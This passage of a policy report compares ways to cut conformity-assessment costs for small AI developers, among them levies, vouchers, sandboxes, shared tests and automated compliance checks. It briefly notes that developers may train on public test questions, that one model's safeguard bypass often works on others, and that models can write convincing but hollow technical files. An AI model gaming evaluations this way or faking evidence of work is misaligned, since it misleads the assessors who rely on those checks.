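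Vouchers work badly when assessors are scarce. If notified bodies can do only 30 assessments a year and 90 firms arrive with €30,000 each from the government, the assessors can raise their prices and the queue will be just as long. The government could prevent the increase by setting the price, but it would still need to train more assessors to shorten the queue. Vouchers also let developers choose their assessor, so one known for being lenient may collect more vouchers.

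Public funding moves the cost to taxpayers, who also benefit if the assessments prevent harm to bystanders. It can help a project with no revenue if applicants don't have to be companies. Heron wouldn't qualify for many small-business programmes because it isn't a business.

### A levy on large developers

Britain already charges large technology companies for regulation. The communications regulator Ofcom recovers the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act from providers with at least £250 million in relevant worldwide revenue, unless their relevant UK revenue is below £10 million, according to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025). Everyone above the line pays the same percentage:

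rate = Ofcom's cost ÷ combined revenue of the companies that pay

Ofcom sent its first invoices in October 2026, after more than 40 providers had reported that they were liable. For planning, it had estimated a rate of 0.02% to 0.03% of revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At 0.025%, a company with £250 million in revenue owes £62,500, while one with £1 less owes nothing. Charging only for revenue above £250 million would remove that jump.

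From January 2027, New York will similarly require large frontier AI developers to share the running costs of the office that administers the RAISE Act, according to Public.Law's text of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. But both levies pay for a regulator, not for small companies' assessments.

A levy could do that as well. Here is an example for one year, with these assumptions:

- Six large developers pay, and their combined AI revenue is €60 billion.
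- The fund supports 500 small developers, paying €40,595 for each assessment and €29,277 for preparation (the BSI example and the CEPS study's estimate).
- A second assessor re-checks a random 20% of the results, at €20,000 each.
- Administration adds 10%.

| Item | Cost (€) |
|---|---|
| 500 assessments | 20,297,500 |
| Preparation | 14,638,500 |
| 100 re-checks | 2,000,000 |
| Administration | 3,693,600 |
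| **Total** | **40,629,600** |

The levy rate is €40.6 million ÷ €60 billion, or about 0.07%. A company with €5 billion in AI revenue would pay €3.4 million. If the large developers passed the whole levy on to their customers, a camera firm that spends €20,000 a year on a rented model would pay about €14 more.

The weakest assumption is probably the number of applicants. If 2,000 firms qualified, the rate would rise to 0.27%. Funding also doesn't increase the supply of assessors. At nine days each, 500 assessments would take 4,500 working days, which is a year's work for about 23 people at 200 days each, not counting re-checks.

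Free assessment also gives applicants less reason to prepare well, since the fund pays for the extra days when a file is disorganized. The fund could cap the number of days it covers or ask firms with revenue to pay a small share. The six large developers would be paying to assess firms that may compete with them, so they shouldn't choose the assessors or see confidential results. If the fund assigned the assessors, it would also remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their own.

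Large developers could object that they have no connection to a casino camera that runs on someone else's model. Kendall (2025), *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*, states the British government's position that companies earning money from online services should cover the costs of regulating them. That principle supports New York's levy better than this one, which would make some companies pay for others' products.

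Defining AI revenue would also cause disputes. Ofcom had to ask some providers for more information about their services and revenue, and a company that adds AI to a search engine would have similar trouble separating its AI revenue from its search revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists other possible tax bases, including tokens. Tokens are easier to count, but a tax on them could also fall on a small company that hosts Heron.

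### Free testing by governments

Government institutes could offer small developers the free tests they already give large companies, but testing can be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of a hack at Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. A small developer couldn't provide that much computing.

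Free tests suit open-weight models especially well, because an institute can download Heron and test it without anyone applying, signing a form or negotiating access. Closed models are harder to access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in UK regulation.

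The main limit is capacity. Institutes sensibly spend their time on the most dangerous models, so Heron might wait for years. A public test report also isn't a certificate unless the law accepts it as one. Governments can save some work by testing together. Nine of them, including Singapore, Japan and Kenya, announced a joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

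### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer builds and tests a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. The AI Act makes access free for small and medium-sized firms, apart from exceptional costs. At the end, the authority writes a report that notified bodies must take into account. A firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people.

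A sandbox can lower the total cost. The recruitment firm could learn what counts as enough evidence of fairness before it spends €50,000 on the wrong tests. If the authority published the answer, other firms could avoid the same mistake, much as later applicants to the FDA seem to have learned from the first. If it kept the answer private, only the few firms in the sandbox would benefit from the free advice.

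EU countries have until 2 August 2027 to set up national sandboxes, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox*, a July 2026 scan, suggests that few sandboxes outside Spain were running, though it is thin evidence. Spain chose 12 systems for its first round. If all 27 member states took 12 at a time, there would be 324 places.

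The amendment also lets the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. But the sandbox covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, so the recruitment firm, which rents its model from another company, probably couldn't use it. The firm may gain more from testing in real conditions outside a sandbox, which the Act already allowed for uses such as recruitment. The amendment extends such testing to AI in regulated products, so Fernlight could try its software in a hospital before certification, with safeguards.

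An authority that has spent a year helping a firm may be reluctant to conclude that the firm's product is unsafe, so someone who didn't supervise the project should make the final assessment. Volunteers could in principle take part in a sandbox, but a year of meetings with officials is a lot to ask of people with other jobs.

### Tests that everyone can use

If 300 recruitment firms each spend €50,000 writing a fairness test, they spend €15 million in total. If a standards body spends €500,000 on one good test and each firm pays €2,000 to run it, the total is €1.1 million. A volunteer project can run the test and pay only for the computing. Shared tests also let buyers compare results, and assessors spend less time judging unfamiliar methods.

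Once the questions are public, though, developers may train on them, sometimes by accident because copies end up in their training data. Companies often won't promise not to train on evaluators' questions, according to Brundage and colleagues. One solution is to publish practice questions and keep a second set secret, replacing some of the secret questions every year. A levy or public grant would be a better way to fund this than a fee for each user.

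A common test can also miss faults specific to one product. Heron could pass in English and still give dangerous advice about medicines in Portuguese. The camera firm needs photographs taken in dim casinos, which a general set of faces may not include. If the test questions have to stay secret, developers would need to send their models to a trusted tester.

### Using one assessment more than once

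A firm that sells in three countries may need three assessments. At €40,595 each, they would cost €121,785. If two of the countries accepted the first country's assessment and spent €5,000 each checking local requirements, the total would be €50,595.

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can already rely on one audit of a manufacturer's quality system, under the Medical Device Single Audit Program. The EU's AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to work as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. American states have started with incident reports rather than assessments. In New York, as in California, a developer can use a federal incident report if it sends the state a copy at the same time, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

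One assessment can also count toward several laws. The EU's amendment confirms that a manufacturer can include the AI Act's quality requirements in the quality system it already runs under a product law. AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's where the two overlap.

Accepting other countries' assessments lowers the total cost without weakening the check if the assessors are equally good. If they aren't, developers will get assessed in the most lenient country and sell everywhere. Some differences between countries also affect how well a system works. For example, a face-recognition system that works well in Finland may work badly in Brazil.

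Assessments can also be reused down the supply chain. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) argues that a firm building on someone else's model should normally rely on the summary of training data that the model's provider must publish, and document only what it controls, such as its own fine-tuning data. This would save Fernlight from investigating a dataset it has never seen. But Fernlight can't rely on old tests of the model's behaviour once it has fine-tuned the model or the provider has altered it. Brundage and colleagues mention an early project, stampr-AI, that tries to detect a provider's changes from outside by comparing a model's "fingerprints".

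Reports of faults should travel down the chain too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a way of breaking one model's safeguards often works on others, and calls for a system to pass such findings to everyone affected. If Inkwell could subscribe to warnings about Heron, the volunteers wouldn't need to know that Inkwell existed.

### Letting software do the paperwork

Services such as Vanta and Drata already collect evidence for SOC 2 reports automatically, for example by reading a cloud provider's settings. *AI Trust OS* (2026) says they substantially reduce the work, but points out that the method doesn't work for AI, because a model's behaviour has to be tested and can't be read from settings.

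Newer tools include some of those tests. Paul and Nandy turned technical requirements of the AI Act into 43 checks that software runs before and after each release. They tested the checks on two companies' systems, a high-risk advice chatbot and a lower-risk content generator. The checks found everything a manual expert audit had found and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. At €150 an hour, the 54 hours saved are worth €8,100.

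Automatic checks can also find problems that a single assessment would miss. In one of Paul and Nandy's examples, a company replaces the documents its chatbot consults, and the share of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. The model hasn't changed, so the company may see no need for a new assessment, but software that runs the tests after every update would detect the increase.

Two systems are a small sample, and the checks don't cover organisational duties. People also still have to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. Automation works best for rules that need no human interpretation, according to *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), but much of the AI Act does need it. For example, somebody has to choose a number for the "appropriate" accuracy the Act requires.

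*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to find gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. Across nine systems, the agents scored 0.831 on F1 (1 is perfect), which accounts for both missed gaps and false alarms. The best alternative scored 0.533. If missed gaps and false alarms were equally common, the agents would miss about one gap in six, so an expert still has to check the result.

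*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automation will become the only feasible way to comply. Its most convincing reason is that AI systems change too fast for manual checks to keep up.

Automation lowers the total cost, but the saving may go to whoever sells the software. The company modelled by Pellegrino and colleagues spends €146,400 a year on compliance software, so a small firm needs cheap or free tools to benefit. When a language model can write a convincing technical file in an hour, the file is also weaker evidence that anyone did the work it describes, so assessors will have to spend more of their time testing the product.

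### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Total cost | Effect on the check | Project with no revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Lower | None below the line | Helps, if exempt |
| Size-based fees | Moved to larger clients | Little, if someone covers the full cost | Helps only if the fee is near zero |
| Public money or vouchers | Moved to taxpayers | Little, but vouchers may reward leniency | Helps, if eligible |
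| Levy on large developers | Moved to them and their customers | Stronger, if the fund assigns assessors | Pays the bill; someone must still apply |
| Government testing | Moved to taxpayers | Strong, but for few models | Helps open-weight models most |
| Sandboxes | Lower, if the lessons are public | Weaker if the supervisor also decides | Takes a lot of time |
| Shared tests | Lower | Stronger at first; weaker if developers train on them | Helps a lot |
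| Reused assessments | Lower | Only as good as the weakest assessor | Helps those who build on the project |
| Automated compliance | Lower | Stronger for repeated tests, weaker for paperwork | Helps if the tools are free |
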